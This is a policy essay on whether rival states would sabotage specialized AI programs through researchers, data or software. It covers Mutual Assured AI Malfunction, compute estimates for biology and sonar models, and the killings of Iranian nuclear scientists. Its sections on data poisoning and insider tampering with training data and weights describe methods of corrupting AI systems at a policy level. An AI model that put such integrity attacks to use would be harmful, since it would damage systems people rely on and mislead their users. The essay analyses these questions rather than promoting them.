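# Sabotage of specialized AI programs through researchers, data and software instead of hardware

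## What does it mean to sabotage an AI program through its people, data or software?

Sabotaging an artificial intelligence (AI) program means deliberately damaging something the project needs to build its AI system, in order to delay or ruin the project. States have long done this to one another's weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Sabotage is preventive when a state acts before the project has produced a threat and no attack is imminent. Preventive sabotage can be secret or open.

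Since 2025, security policy analysts have debated whether states will, and should, treat AI projects the same way. Most of that debate concerns the largest projects, which aim at general ability across nearly all intellectual work and whose computers fill whole data centres. A specialized (or narrow) AI program aims to build a system that excels in one domain, such as protein design or sonar analysis, without general ability. It may need far fewer computers. If so, a rival trying to stop it might have more success targeting its researchers, data or code than its computers.

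### What a specialized program needs

Suppose a small state laboratory trains a model to detect submarines from sonar recordings. Several nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find, so those powers have reason to fear a detector that works.

The laboratory collects sound from hydrophones (underwater microphones) and labels each clip with the vessel that made the sound, if any. Software turns each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is over time, and a neural network guesses the label from the picture. After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Finally, the staff test the trained network on recordings not used in training.

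This work has five inputs:

- Researchers: the people who design the model, decide which recordings to trust and notice when a result is too good to be true. Part of what they bring is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and that documents do not fully record.
- Data: the recordings and their labels.
- Software: the laboratory's own code, the outside libraries on which that code builds, and the trained weights, which end up as a file like any other.
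- Computing power: the processors that do the arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which specialists count in FLOP (floating-point operations).
- Energy: electricity for the processors and for cooling them.

Researchers in underwater sound recognition complain about data more than any other input. *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025) attributes the scarcity of recordings to underwater equipment being expensive and hard to maintain. The public collections are small. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, report about 2.8 hours of recordings in ShipsEar and about 47 hours in DeepShip, two of the most widely used. Their own collection has 4,521 hours, selected from 20,000 hours of raw sound from a Canadian ocean observatory. They also warn that a larger network cannot make up for a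 narrow range of recordings, so a laboratory could not overcome the shortage just by buying more processors.

All of this concerns surface ships, and submarines are probably harder. Cao and colleagues could label their recordings using the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity and position, but a submerged submarine sends no such messages. The laboratory would have to label its recordings using its navy's knowledge of where its own submarines had been, or intelligence about other countries' submarines, and no public archive could supply either.

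### Copying, destroying and corrupting

Talk of "attacks" on AI programs often runs together three acts with quite different effects.

Suppose first that a rival's spies copy the laboratory's recordings and code. The rival gains a dataset and perhaps a head start, but this is not sabotage, because the laboratory still has everything it needs to continue training. If the rival wanted to prevent anyone from having a working submarine detector, the theft may even have set back that aim, since two states can now build one. Theft can still have side effects that harm a project, such as showing a saboteur where it is weak or, if the theft is discovered, interrupting work while the staff check their systems.

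Policy documents tend to list theft and sabotage separately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, names theft, sabotage and coercion as separate hostile acts that an American deterrence strategy should address. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. It recommends that policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how the United States would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft is therefore a fallback in case prevention fails or is never tried.

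Destruction removes an input, as when the rival deletes the recordings, wrecks the processors or kills a researcher. The laboratory usually learns of the loss quickly, and the delay to its work depends on how long a replacement takes, which can vary enormously even for the same input. Replacing the recordings may take years at sea if the only copy is gone, but if a second copy is stored in another building, the staff can restore it and continue working.

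Corruption, known more generally as an integrity attack, makes an input unreliable while leaving it in use. The data or software still seem to work, but the results are wrong. Data poisoning is a type of integrity attack that alters training data so that the model trained on them fails or misbehaves. In the sonar laboratory, a poisoned collection might yield a model that misses the boats it was built to detect. If nobody notices, the navy may rely on a detector that does not work, which is worse than having none. If somebody does notice, the laboratory has to establish how far back the damage goes and which earlier results still stand, and this checking may delay the work more than the original fault did. Corruption can therefore cause delay, failure in use, or both, whereas destruction causes only delay or, if the loss is bad enough, abandonment.

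People fit this scheme less neatly than files do. A rival can't copy a researcher, but it can recruit one who stays at work and copies documents for it. A researcher who leaves for the rival takes tacit knowledge along, so the rival gains what the laboratory loses. If a rival bribes or blackmails an employee into damaging the laboratory's data, the target is the data, and the employee is the means of reaching it. Killing a researcher makes the person the target. Both are sabotage "through people", but they are very different morally and cause delay in different ways.

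### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

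A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use this power, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state can foresee this, each has a reason to hold back. The name for this arrangement, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics who doubt that the arrangement would be stable, insist that MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

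The means of sabotage escalate from covert interference to strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) groups them into covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as missiles and which the proposal keeps in reserve. Covert sabotage includes secretly interfering with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. Barnett and Scher, who analyse a similar arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage", give as examples poisoning training data on the internet, interfering with a data centre's power supply or with chip manufacturing, and physically attacking data centres. The CNAS report follows much the same order. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, it suggests physical infiltration or cyberattack, and calls missiles and bombs the final and most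 dangerous option.

The March 2025 paper mentions people only as insiders, whether well placed or blackmailed, who could carry out sabotage by tampering with model weights, training data or chip factories. It does not list killing or injuring researchers as a method, and neither do Barnett and Scher in their examples. Anyone who cites MAIM as a proposal to attack scientists has misread it, although blackmail already wrongs a person.

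Hendrycks and Khoja explain why large facilities suit this scheme. The most advanced AI projects require hardware worth billions of dollars. Their data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that burying them is difficult. They estimate that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A rival can therefore see the target, reach it, and expect the damage to last.

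Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if states can see and disrupt one another's projects within the "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance in secret beyond what its rivals will tolerate. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high as long as leading systems need many thousands of advanced chips. But if a dangerous ability required only a small amount of further training on an existing model, other states might have no early warning and find the work very hard to prevent.

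The sonar laboratory is plausibly in that position already. From outside, a few racks of processors in a naval institute look like any other office computing. The laboratory also falls outside MAIM as its proponents describe it, because a submarine detector is not a bid for superintelligence and would not bring dominance over everything else. But the incentive for sabotage still applies, since a state whose missile submarines were about to become detectable could see even a program without general intelligence as a threat to its survival.

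### The argument in four premises

The idea that sabotage would shift away from hardware can now be put more exactly:

Premise 1: Specialized AI programs need little training compute.

Premise 2: Their hardware is therefore easy to replace, and destroying it buys little delay.

Premise 3: Their researchers, their data or their code are not easy to replace.

Premise 4: A state bent on sabotage will therefore turn to researchers, data or code.

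The running example gives some support to the first premise. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a deliberately small model that sorted newly encountered ships into the right classes. How far this holds for other specialized programs, some of which are much larger, has to be measured. The second premise does not follow from the first alone, because a laboratory that uses few chips may still be unable to buy new ones if it is under an embargo.

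Because the third premise uses the word "or", one irreplaceable input is enough to make it true, and which input that is will differ from program to program. An essential input may still be easy to replace. The laboratory cannot run for an hour without electricity, but it can usually get electricity back within days. In the sonar case, data look like the strongest candidate for an irreplaceable input, but the evidence is mixed. The small model just mentioned learned from recordings without labels, and when labels were scarce, its performance fell less sharply than that of label-dependent training. Cao and colleagues got their best result on one test of ship recognition after pre-training, a first stage of training without labels, on both underwater recordings and a general collection of everyday sounds. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) reports that in the neighbouring field of sonar images, where public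 collections often hold only hundreds to a few thousand examples, researchers have made up for the shortage with simulated data from physical models of how objects scatter sound. A laboratory that lost its recordings could therefore start again with other data. It would most miss the labelled submarine recordings, but a careful laboratory would keep copies of those in more than one place.

The fourth premise is really a conclusion, and it does not follow from the other three alone. It assumes that a saboteur picks targets by how long they take to replace. A state would also consider whether it could reach the target, whether the victim could trace the attack, and how the victim might respond. *Against racing to AGI* describes how the largest projects could become so well defended against cyberattack and other sabotage that only the threat of missiles would be left. So although cheap hardware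 gives a state a reason to sabotage something else, difficulty reaching other targets can push it back towards hardware. The phrase "bent on sabotage" also rules out alternatives, such as building quieter submarines in response to a submarine detector.

Finally, "will turn to" is a prediction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes descriptive MAIM, the claim that states will behave this way, from normative MAIM, the claim that people should try to make such an arrangement more likely and more stable. The March 2025 paper defends both, and readers have sometimes confused them. The four premises are all descriptive. Even if they were all true, they would not make it permissible for a state to kill a scientist or poison a dataset.

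## Do specialized AI programs need too little computing power for attacks on hardware to work?

The idea that sabotage would shift away from hardware assumes that specialized AI programs need little computing power for training, so destroying their processors would delay them only slightly. Published figures support the assumption about computing power for most kinds of program. The length of the delay also depends on where a program gets its processors and what other equipment it uses.

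A training run takes C ÷ (N × r) seconds, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors and r is the number of useful operations each processor performs per second. A common reference point is the H100, an AI processor (or GPU, graphics processing unit) that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At best it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable value for r.

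At that speed, 100 chips get through 10²³ FLOP in about 29 days. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that used more than this amount of computation to train mainly on biological sequences, according to *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a general model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about 145 days and 100 chips almost 400 years.

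These comparisons are rough because companies rarely publish the training compute of their largest models. Newer models may have used more than Grok 4, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, another general model, "speculative". An error of a factor of two or three would matter little, because the gap in compute between specialized and general models is much larger.

### How much compute specialized systems have used

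The best figures come from biology. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, estimates training compute for several systems, including Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The estimates match a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token, where a token is one unit of data (here, one letter of DNA). The rule gives 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) for Evo 2, which has 40.3 billion weights, and almost exactly 10²³ for a smaller version with 7 billion weights, trained on 2.4 trillion letters.

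Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. That implies about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold, though AlphaFold has had several versions and the figure is only rough.

Brain scans are a useful civilian stand-in for military sensor data because both are instrument recordings that change over time. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the compute used to train several models on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. The larger of two versions of BrainLM took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

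In the table below, a chip-day is the work one H100 does in a day at the assumed speed, about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| System | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, larger version | Brain scans | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 6 |
| Evo 1 | Genomes of microbes | 1.3 × 10²² | 365 |
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | about 1.5 × 10²² | about 430 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | Genomes | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2,900 |
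| xTrimo | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | 17,000 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 31,000 |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 65,000 |
| Grok 4 | General | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.5 million |

Game-playing systems can also need little computing power to train. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players command armies and see only part of the map. The agent trained by playing against itself for seven days on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-days. It then came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the player the game's community regards as its best ever by 189 games to 67.

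The brain-scan study's method of multiplying the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples also gives a rough figure for the sonar laboratory. For the smaller BrainLM, one example takes about 10¹² operations. Suppose that a ten-second sonar clip takes the same number and that training goes through Cao and colleagues' 4,521 hours of ship recordings 100 times. That makes about 160 million examples and 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or five days on a single chip. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, seven chips could finish in about a week.

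Most of the biology systems in the table are unusually large. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 and found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion weights. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP where Epoch could estimate it. A run at the bottom of that range would take about four minutes on one H100. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top models trained on protein sequences used about ten times as much compute as models built to predict one property, such as structure.

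So the first premise holds comfortably if "little" means little compared with the largest general models. Even Evo 2 used less than a two-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. But the compute used by specialized programs varies by a factor of 10,000 or more. The sonar laboratory could train its model on hardware that fits under a desk, whereas Evo 2 required over 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. That is a sizeable installation, though tiny beside the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

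The most ambitious specialized programs are also using more compute. Epoch's analysis of protein models found that the compute used to train the largest ones had grown about 3.7-fold per year since 2021, somewhat slower than the fivefold growth for leading language models. But any given amount of training is getting cheaper, since the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% per year since 2023. A saboteur trying to prevent a fixed ability, such as detecting a certain class of submarine, therefore faces a program that needs less hardware each year.

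### Costs beyond the final training run

Training figures usually count only the run that produced the finished model, so they can be well below the computing power a project needs, as with Evo 2. On the assumptions above, 2,000 chips would complete its final run in about 33 days, but Arc Institute says training took several months. This is probably partly because Brixi and colleagues' estimate leaves out the extra operations needed to process very long stretches of DNA. The chips may also have run more slowly than assumed.

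Experiments add to the computing power that developers need. Brixi and colleagues tried different mixtures of training data and found that training on long raw genomes from complex organisms gave poor results, because most of that DNA lies outside genes. They could learn this only by training models that they would not keep. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that large AI companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find which training recipes work before they commit to an expensive run.

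Straka and colleagues describe their experiments in enough detail to add up the computing time. They compared four settings of one training technique, with five one-day runs of each, and two ways of rewarding the agent, with eight two-day runs in all. These runs took 36 GPU-days, more than the 28 used for the final agent, and the total excludes other large runs made during development.

Suppose a program needs ten times the compute of its final run. The game-playing agent would then need 280 GPU-days, which 100 chips could provide in under three days. The smaller Evo 2 would need 100 chips for most of a year, or 1,000 chips for a month. The full Evo 2 would need its 2,000 chips for about eleven months. The first premise therefore still holds for the smallest programs, but a medium-sized program could lose a good deal if its processors were destroyed. The extra compute is mostly needed by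 whoever does the work first, because a laboratory following a published recipe can skip many of the experiments.

Self-play and simulation can also require a lot of computing power, because the system generates its training data by playing enormous numbers of games. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, was long an example. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that earlier industrial research had spent millions of dollars on computation without surpassing the best human players. Their own system cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat the most decorated Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. They attribute the low cost to learning more from each game and to a simulator that handles millions of moves per second.

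Straka and colleagues also succeeded because they had a fast simulator, which greatly reduced the hardware they needed. An older simulator of their game processed 8,800 turns per second on a machine with 64 processor threads. Their rewritten version processed 684,000 per second on the same machine and 42.8 million on one H200, a later relative of the H100.

A military program might need more computing power than one that plays a board game. The rules of a board game are exact and take little computation to simulate, but the movement of sound through seawater is hard to simulate accurately and takes far more computation. A system trained in an inaccurate simulator will learn to operate in conditions that differ from those in the real ocean. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Where an accurate simulator is slow, a program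 that learns through self-play could need thousands of processors for training, even though its finished model is small.

### Computing power after training

A finished model still needs processors to run, so a saboteur who failed to stop its training could still attack the hardware that runs it. The computing power needed varies greatly with the task. Straka and colleagues deployed their agent from a laptop without a GPU, at two moves per second. A sonar detector of similar size would probably need little more than a computer on the ship or at the shore station, so destroying the processors that trained it would not stop its use.

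Design programs, by contrast, can often get better results by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA with a chosen pattern of open regions, which a cell's machinery can readily reach, and closed regions, which it can't. Evo 2 generated the sequence in short chunks, with many alternatives for each chunk. Other models scored the alternatives against the desired pattern, and the search continued from the best two. With 30 or more alternatives per step, the designs scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of open and closed regions. Latent Space, a technology publication, reports that ESMFold2, a more recent protein model, also improves when it uses more computing power for each design.

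In the Evo 2 experiment, quality rose roughly logarithmically with computing power, so each doubling of computing power improved quality by about the same amount. Destroying half the chips would therefore lower quality by one such step, or make each design take twice as long. Heavy use of computing power after training makes the chips a more valuable target, but destroying only some of them may achieve little.

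### Programs built on general models

Some specialized programs use little compute because they build on models that someone else has already used a lot of compute to train. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the biology models, or about one in five, started from an existing model. Most of those existing models were also biology models. The most common was ESM-2, a family of protein models on which other teams had built 58 systems.

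A program that adapts a general language model can save much more computing power. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of an existing large model for use under national control. The larger version took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200. A hundred B200s could do this training in about 37 days, using less than a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute. A lighter adjustment to a smaller model in the same project took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 49 hours on one B200.

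Specialized AI programs depend on general models, and how they get access to those models determines whether an attack on a data centre could stop their work. If a laboratory has already downloaded a model's weights, destroying the data centre that trained the model only deprives the laboratory of the chance to use a better successor. If the laboratory instead sends requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers, an attack on those computers could stop its work at once. A government with influence over the developer could achieve the same end much less dangerously by having it close the laboratory's account.

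### Instruments and laboratories

"Hardware" in the AI sabotage debate normally means processors. But many specialized programs depend on other machines to produce their data or test their output, and these machines can be harder to replace than processors.

Epoch AI concludes from its survey that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. For example, Evo 2 was trained with a record amount of compute for a biology model, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms to reduce the risk of misuse. Despite this compute, the model performed poorly on those viruses, and its scores bore no relation to measured properties of proteins from viruses that infect people.

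Profluent, a company that uses AI to design proteins, is more optimistic. It told Fortune (2025) that the gains from larger protein models come mostly from more data, and that companies are nowhere near running out of it. Profluent has a commercial interest in saying so, but the two views are compatible. Databases hold vast numbers of raw sequences, while measurements of a protein's structure or function are much scarcer because someone has to make each one in a laboratory.

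Those measurements require equipment. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, is the most widely used training source in Epoch AI's survey. Researchers determine these structures with instruments such as cryo-electron microscopes, which image frozen molecules with a beam of electrons. ESMFold2 also draws on data from these microscopes. Destroying a microscope could stop a program from collecting new structures of its own, but it would not erase those already public.

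A program that must produce working molecules, not only plausible sequences, also has to make and measure them. Brixi and colleagues judged their DNA designs by the predictions of other models, and they note that feedback from experiments may be necessary to improve how well the designs function. The pace of such a program may then depend on laboratory space, trained staff and the time cells take to grow.

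The scarce input differs across the other examples. For the game-playing systems, it is the simulator and the knowledge of how to train on it, since data is easy to produce once the simulator exists. Straka and colleagues have published their code, so neither is scarce any longer for that game. For brain-scan models, processors cost very little compared with scanners and with scanning enough people. The sonar laboratory similarly relies on hydrophones at sea and the vessels that install and repair them. A saboteur could damage these more easily than it could reach the recordings stored ashore, but this would interrupt only future collection, and the laboratory could continue to train on the recordings it already had.

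If specialized AI programs need too little computing power for attacks on processors to work, a saboteur might attack instruments, which are also hardware, before turning to people, data or software.

### When processors are easy to replace

The delay from losing processors is the time it takes to replace them plus the time it takes to repeat lost work. Training software normally saves the weights at intervals, so a laboratory that keeps these copies elsewhere only has to repeat the work done since the last one. Suppose the laboratory training the smaller Evo 2 loses its 100 chips on the twentieth day, has a copy from the previous evening and takes two weeks to rent replacements. The attack would delay training by about 15 days.

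A buyer with money and access to the market can realistically rent 100 chips, or even 2,000. Arc Institute rented the processors for Evo 2 through a cloud service. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which leaves a great deal with others. By contrast, a project that loses a gigawatt-scale data centre may need about two years to build another, based on Epoch's figure for construction times.

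An embargo changes this calculation most for larger programs. Suppose export controls leave a laboratory with chips only a tenth as fast as an H100. On the estimate above, the sonar model would need about 47 days on one of these chips, a minor inconvenience. Not counting any experiments, the smaller Evo 2 would need 100 of them for about 290 days, and the full version would need 2,000 for almost eleven months. If the chips were smuggled or hard to make domestically, losing them could stop the project until the laboratory could replace them.

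The two premises therefore fit best for small sensing models, game-like planning systems with fast simulators, and most models that predict a single property of a protein or molecule. Attacks on processors delay these programs by days or weeks. The premises fit large genome and protein models only if the developer can rent replacement processors. They fit poorly where an embargoed state runs a large program, where accurate simulation is slow, or where useful results require heavy computation long after training. In those cases, a saboteur can still have good reason to attack a specialized program's processors.

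## What did the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists achieve?

If losing its processors would delay a small AI program by only days or weeks, a saboteur might target its researchers instead. The fullest modern record of a state killing another state's scientists comes from Iran, where attacks since 2007 have killed more than twenty people connected with the nuclear program. The killings probably slowed the work of turning uranium into a warhead, but they did not end it. No one knows by how much, because bombing, cyberattacks, sanctions and Iran's own policy changes affected the program over the same years.

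To build a nuclear weapon from uranium, Iran would need both enrichment and weaponization. Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Weaponization turns the enriched uranium into a warhead that a missile can carry. Iran says its nuclear program is peaceful, but in the early 2000s it ran a secret weapons effort called the Amad Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The plan officially ended in 2003 or 2004, and Fakhrizadeh later founded a defence research organization known by its Persian acronym, SPND. Western governments and Israel have long accused SPND of acquiring the knowledge needed for a bomb.

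### The killings from 2007 to 2020

The first death in the record is that of Ardeshir Hassanpour, a physicist at a uranium plant in Isfahan, who reportedly died of gas poisoning in January 2007, according to a review of the early cases in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Tobey, 2020). It may have been an industrial accident.

The later cases are clearer. Attackers killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari that November and Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. On the day Shahriari died, a separate attack wounded his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Another attack killed a scientist in January 2012, the fourth such attack in two years according to a newspaper count cited by the historian Wellerstein (2012).

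Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied involvement. Later accounts, such as Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, attribute the killings of 2010 to 2012 to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Many also blame Israel for killing Fakhrizadeh in November 2020.

These cases come to six deaths if Hassanpour's is included. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that has followed Iran's program for years, also counts six deaths before 2025 in its July 2025 study, *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, puts the number killed since 2007 at ten. It does not list the ten, but the counts may differ because the Institute includes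 only scientists associated with the weapons program, while Jordan and Whitlark include anyone involved in the nuclear program.

The early killings caused fear. *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (Dacey, 2010) reported it among academics the day after Shahriari's death. But the Institute, which makes the strongest case for the effect of the later killings, considers the early ones disruptive in the short term but manageable for Iran in the long term. Abbasi-Davani recovered and ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization from 2011 to 2013. When Fakhrizadeh died, the *Washington Post* reported that the loss would have little effect on the program as it then stood.

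### June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began the Twelve-Day War. It bombed nuclear sites and killed military commanders and scientists, and this time it claimed responsibility at once. The United States bombed three nuclear sites late in the war.

By the next day, the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies had published the names and specialities of nine scientists killed on the opening night (FDD, 2025). The Israeli military later published a list of eleven. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB that at least 14 had died. The Institute for Science and International Security counted 19, the military's eleven plus eight others named in Iranian media. Britain's *Telegraph* later put the number of dead researchers above 30, according to Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale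 nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*.

The counts differ partly because the first ones were made during the war, and partly because they measure different things. The military's list covers people it called senior scientists in Iran's nuclear project. The Institute's longer list covers scientists who reportedly died in the war, whether or not they were targets. It may also count one man twice, since the name Ali Bekai Karimi, from the Iranian media, closely resembles Ali Bakouei Katrimi, a name on the military's list.

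The eleven had an average age of 60, and at least nine were veterans of the Amad Plan. All had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and six had been senior managers there. Ten held or had held university posts, including five professors at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Six were experts in explosives, four in the component that starts the chain reaction, four in measuring test results and at least three in computer simulation. Some were experts in more than one field. The eleven included Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 attack.

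The Institute found no evidence linking any of the other eight to SPND or the Amad Plan, though little information about their careers is public. They include a specialist in antennas and a chemical engineer who worked on turbine blades. Another, Tahereh Taheri, had a doctorate in chemical engineering, but the attack that killed her was apparently aimed at her husband, who was also one of the eleven.

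She was one of many relatives who died. Near the end of the war, Iranian state television reported the death of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, another of the eleven. An attack on the first day had killed his teenage son.

One of the eight, Majid Tajan Jari, was an AI researcher. According to an Iranian news report quoted by the Institute, he was fatally injured when a building across from his home exploded, so he may not have been a target. An Iranian government letter describes a second man as a leading AI specialist, aged 33, but the Institute's search under a similar name found a scholar of international relations. Neither death is good evidence that Israel was attacking Iran's AI research.

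Israel also used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists than it had killed, warning them of death if they worked on nuclear weapons. It offered rewards and safety to people who informed on secret nuclear work. According to Avaz, the *Telegraph* reported that Israel had a list of about 100 scientists. An Iranian official told the newspaper that most of the survivors had left their homes for guarded houses.

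### The war of 2026

The killings resumed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed the chairman of SPND, Jabal Amelian, and a strike in March killed its head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and eight other people. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev (2026), also describes the death of Mohammad Reza Kia. Little is known about him beyond a few research papers and his years as a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets ranged from laboratory workers to factories that made parts for the laboratories.

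Israel's Channel 12 reported that an Israeli attack had probably killed two leaders of a secret electromagnetic project meant to paralyse Israel's power grid, according to Mynet's *İsrail ordu, İran'da iki bilim adamına suikast düzenledi iddiası*. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, Israel has also killed scientists over a specialized military technology unrelated to nuclear weapons.

In June 2026, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). No reliable count of the scientists killed in the war has emerged. Eight months after the previous round, in which Israel killed what its ambassador called the entire group, it was still looking for nuclear scientists to kill and was willing to target much more junior ones. Israel may have seen the program recovering, or it may have used the war to pursue people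 it would otherwise have left alone.

### Did Iran lose knowledge it could not replace?

The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the killings of June 2025 did far more damage than the earlier ones. Because Iran's weapons work was so secret, the Institute thinks that probably only a few people fully knew its latest developments and how the parts were meant to fit together, and Israel killed people at that level. Israel also destroyed laboratories and a copy of Iran's nuclear archive, so successors would have fewer records to learn from. They would also fear for their own lives and perhaps their families' lives, knowing that any colleague might be an informant.

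Killing several specialists in the same field can do more damage than killing the same number spread across a program, because it also removes the people who could have taken over their work. FDD describes three of the dead as among the few Iranians able to calculate the explosive yield of a nuclear weapon. All three taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University. But FDD relied partly on unnamed Western officials, and its description is difficult to check.

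Nuclear work also depends heavily on tacit knowledge. It takes years to learn to run centrifuges or convert uranium into a gas, Joseph Rodgers, Heather Williams and Joseph Bermudez point out in *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They think killing leading scientists can do as much damage as destroying buildings.

Other specialists expect Iran to recover. Mark Fitzpatrick, a nonproliferation expert and former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that blueprints survive and that a new generation of doctoral students will eventually work out what it needs to know. Lova Rinel, an analyst at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, said the earlier killings had delayed Iran's progress but not stopped it. Tobey argues that any nuclear weapons program involves hundreds of key people, and that a country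 with enough scientists to run one can survive the loss of several. He thinks the army could probably have found another capable manager even if General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, had died.

Tobey also questions whether seniority shows who matters most to a program. A saboteur would have to know whose skills the program will need next, rather than who contributed most in the past. Building a crude bomb now depends more on engineering than on science, so the technicians who operate the machinery may be harder to do without than the professors. This makes it hard to infer the damage from the eleven scientists' titles. Their average age of 60 could mean that their deaths did more damage or less. They had rare experience from the Amad Plan, but much of it was over twenty years old, and a well-run program would already have been preparing to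 replace them.

Some evidence suggests that Iran did prepare. The Institute's own study quotes records of meetings in 2003, when the leaders of the Amad Plan were deciding how to preserve its work in a smaller and better hidden form. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, one of the scientists who died in 2025, wanted colleagues to document everything they had done. Ali-Mohammadi, killed in 2010, wanted them to gather all the scientific records and keep their best staff. Israeli experts quoted by the *Telegraph* said that every key scientist had at least one deputy and worked in a group of two or three. That arrangement protects a program well against isolated killings, but less well against an attack on many scientists at once, which may kill the deputies too.

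Iran could also train or find replacements. Responsible Statecraft (2020) reports that the Revolutionary Guards, an elite military force that protects Iran's political system, pay for large numbers of students each year at a university close to them. According to Al Majalla, scientists connected with SPND visited Russian military research institutions at least twice in 2024. Help from abroad could replace some knowledge faster than training students at home.

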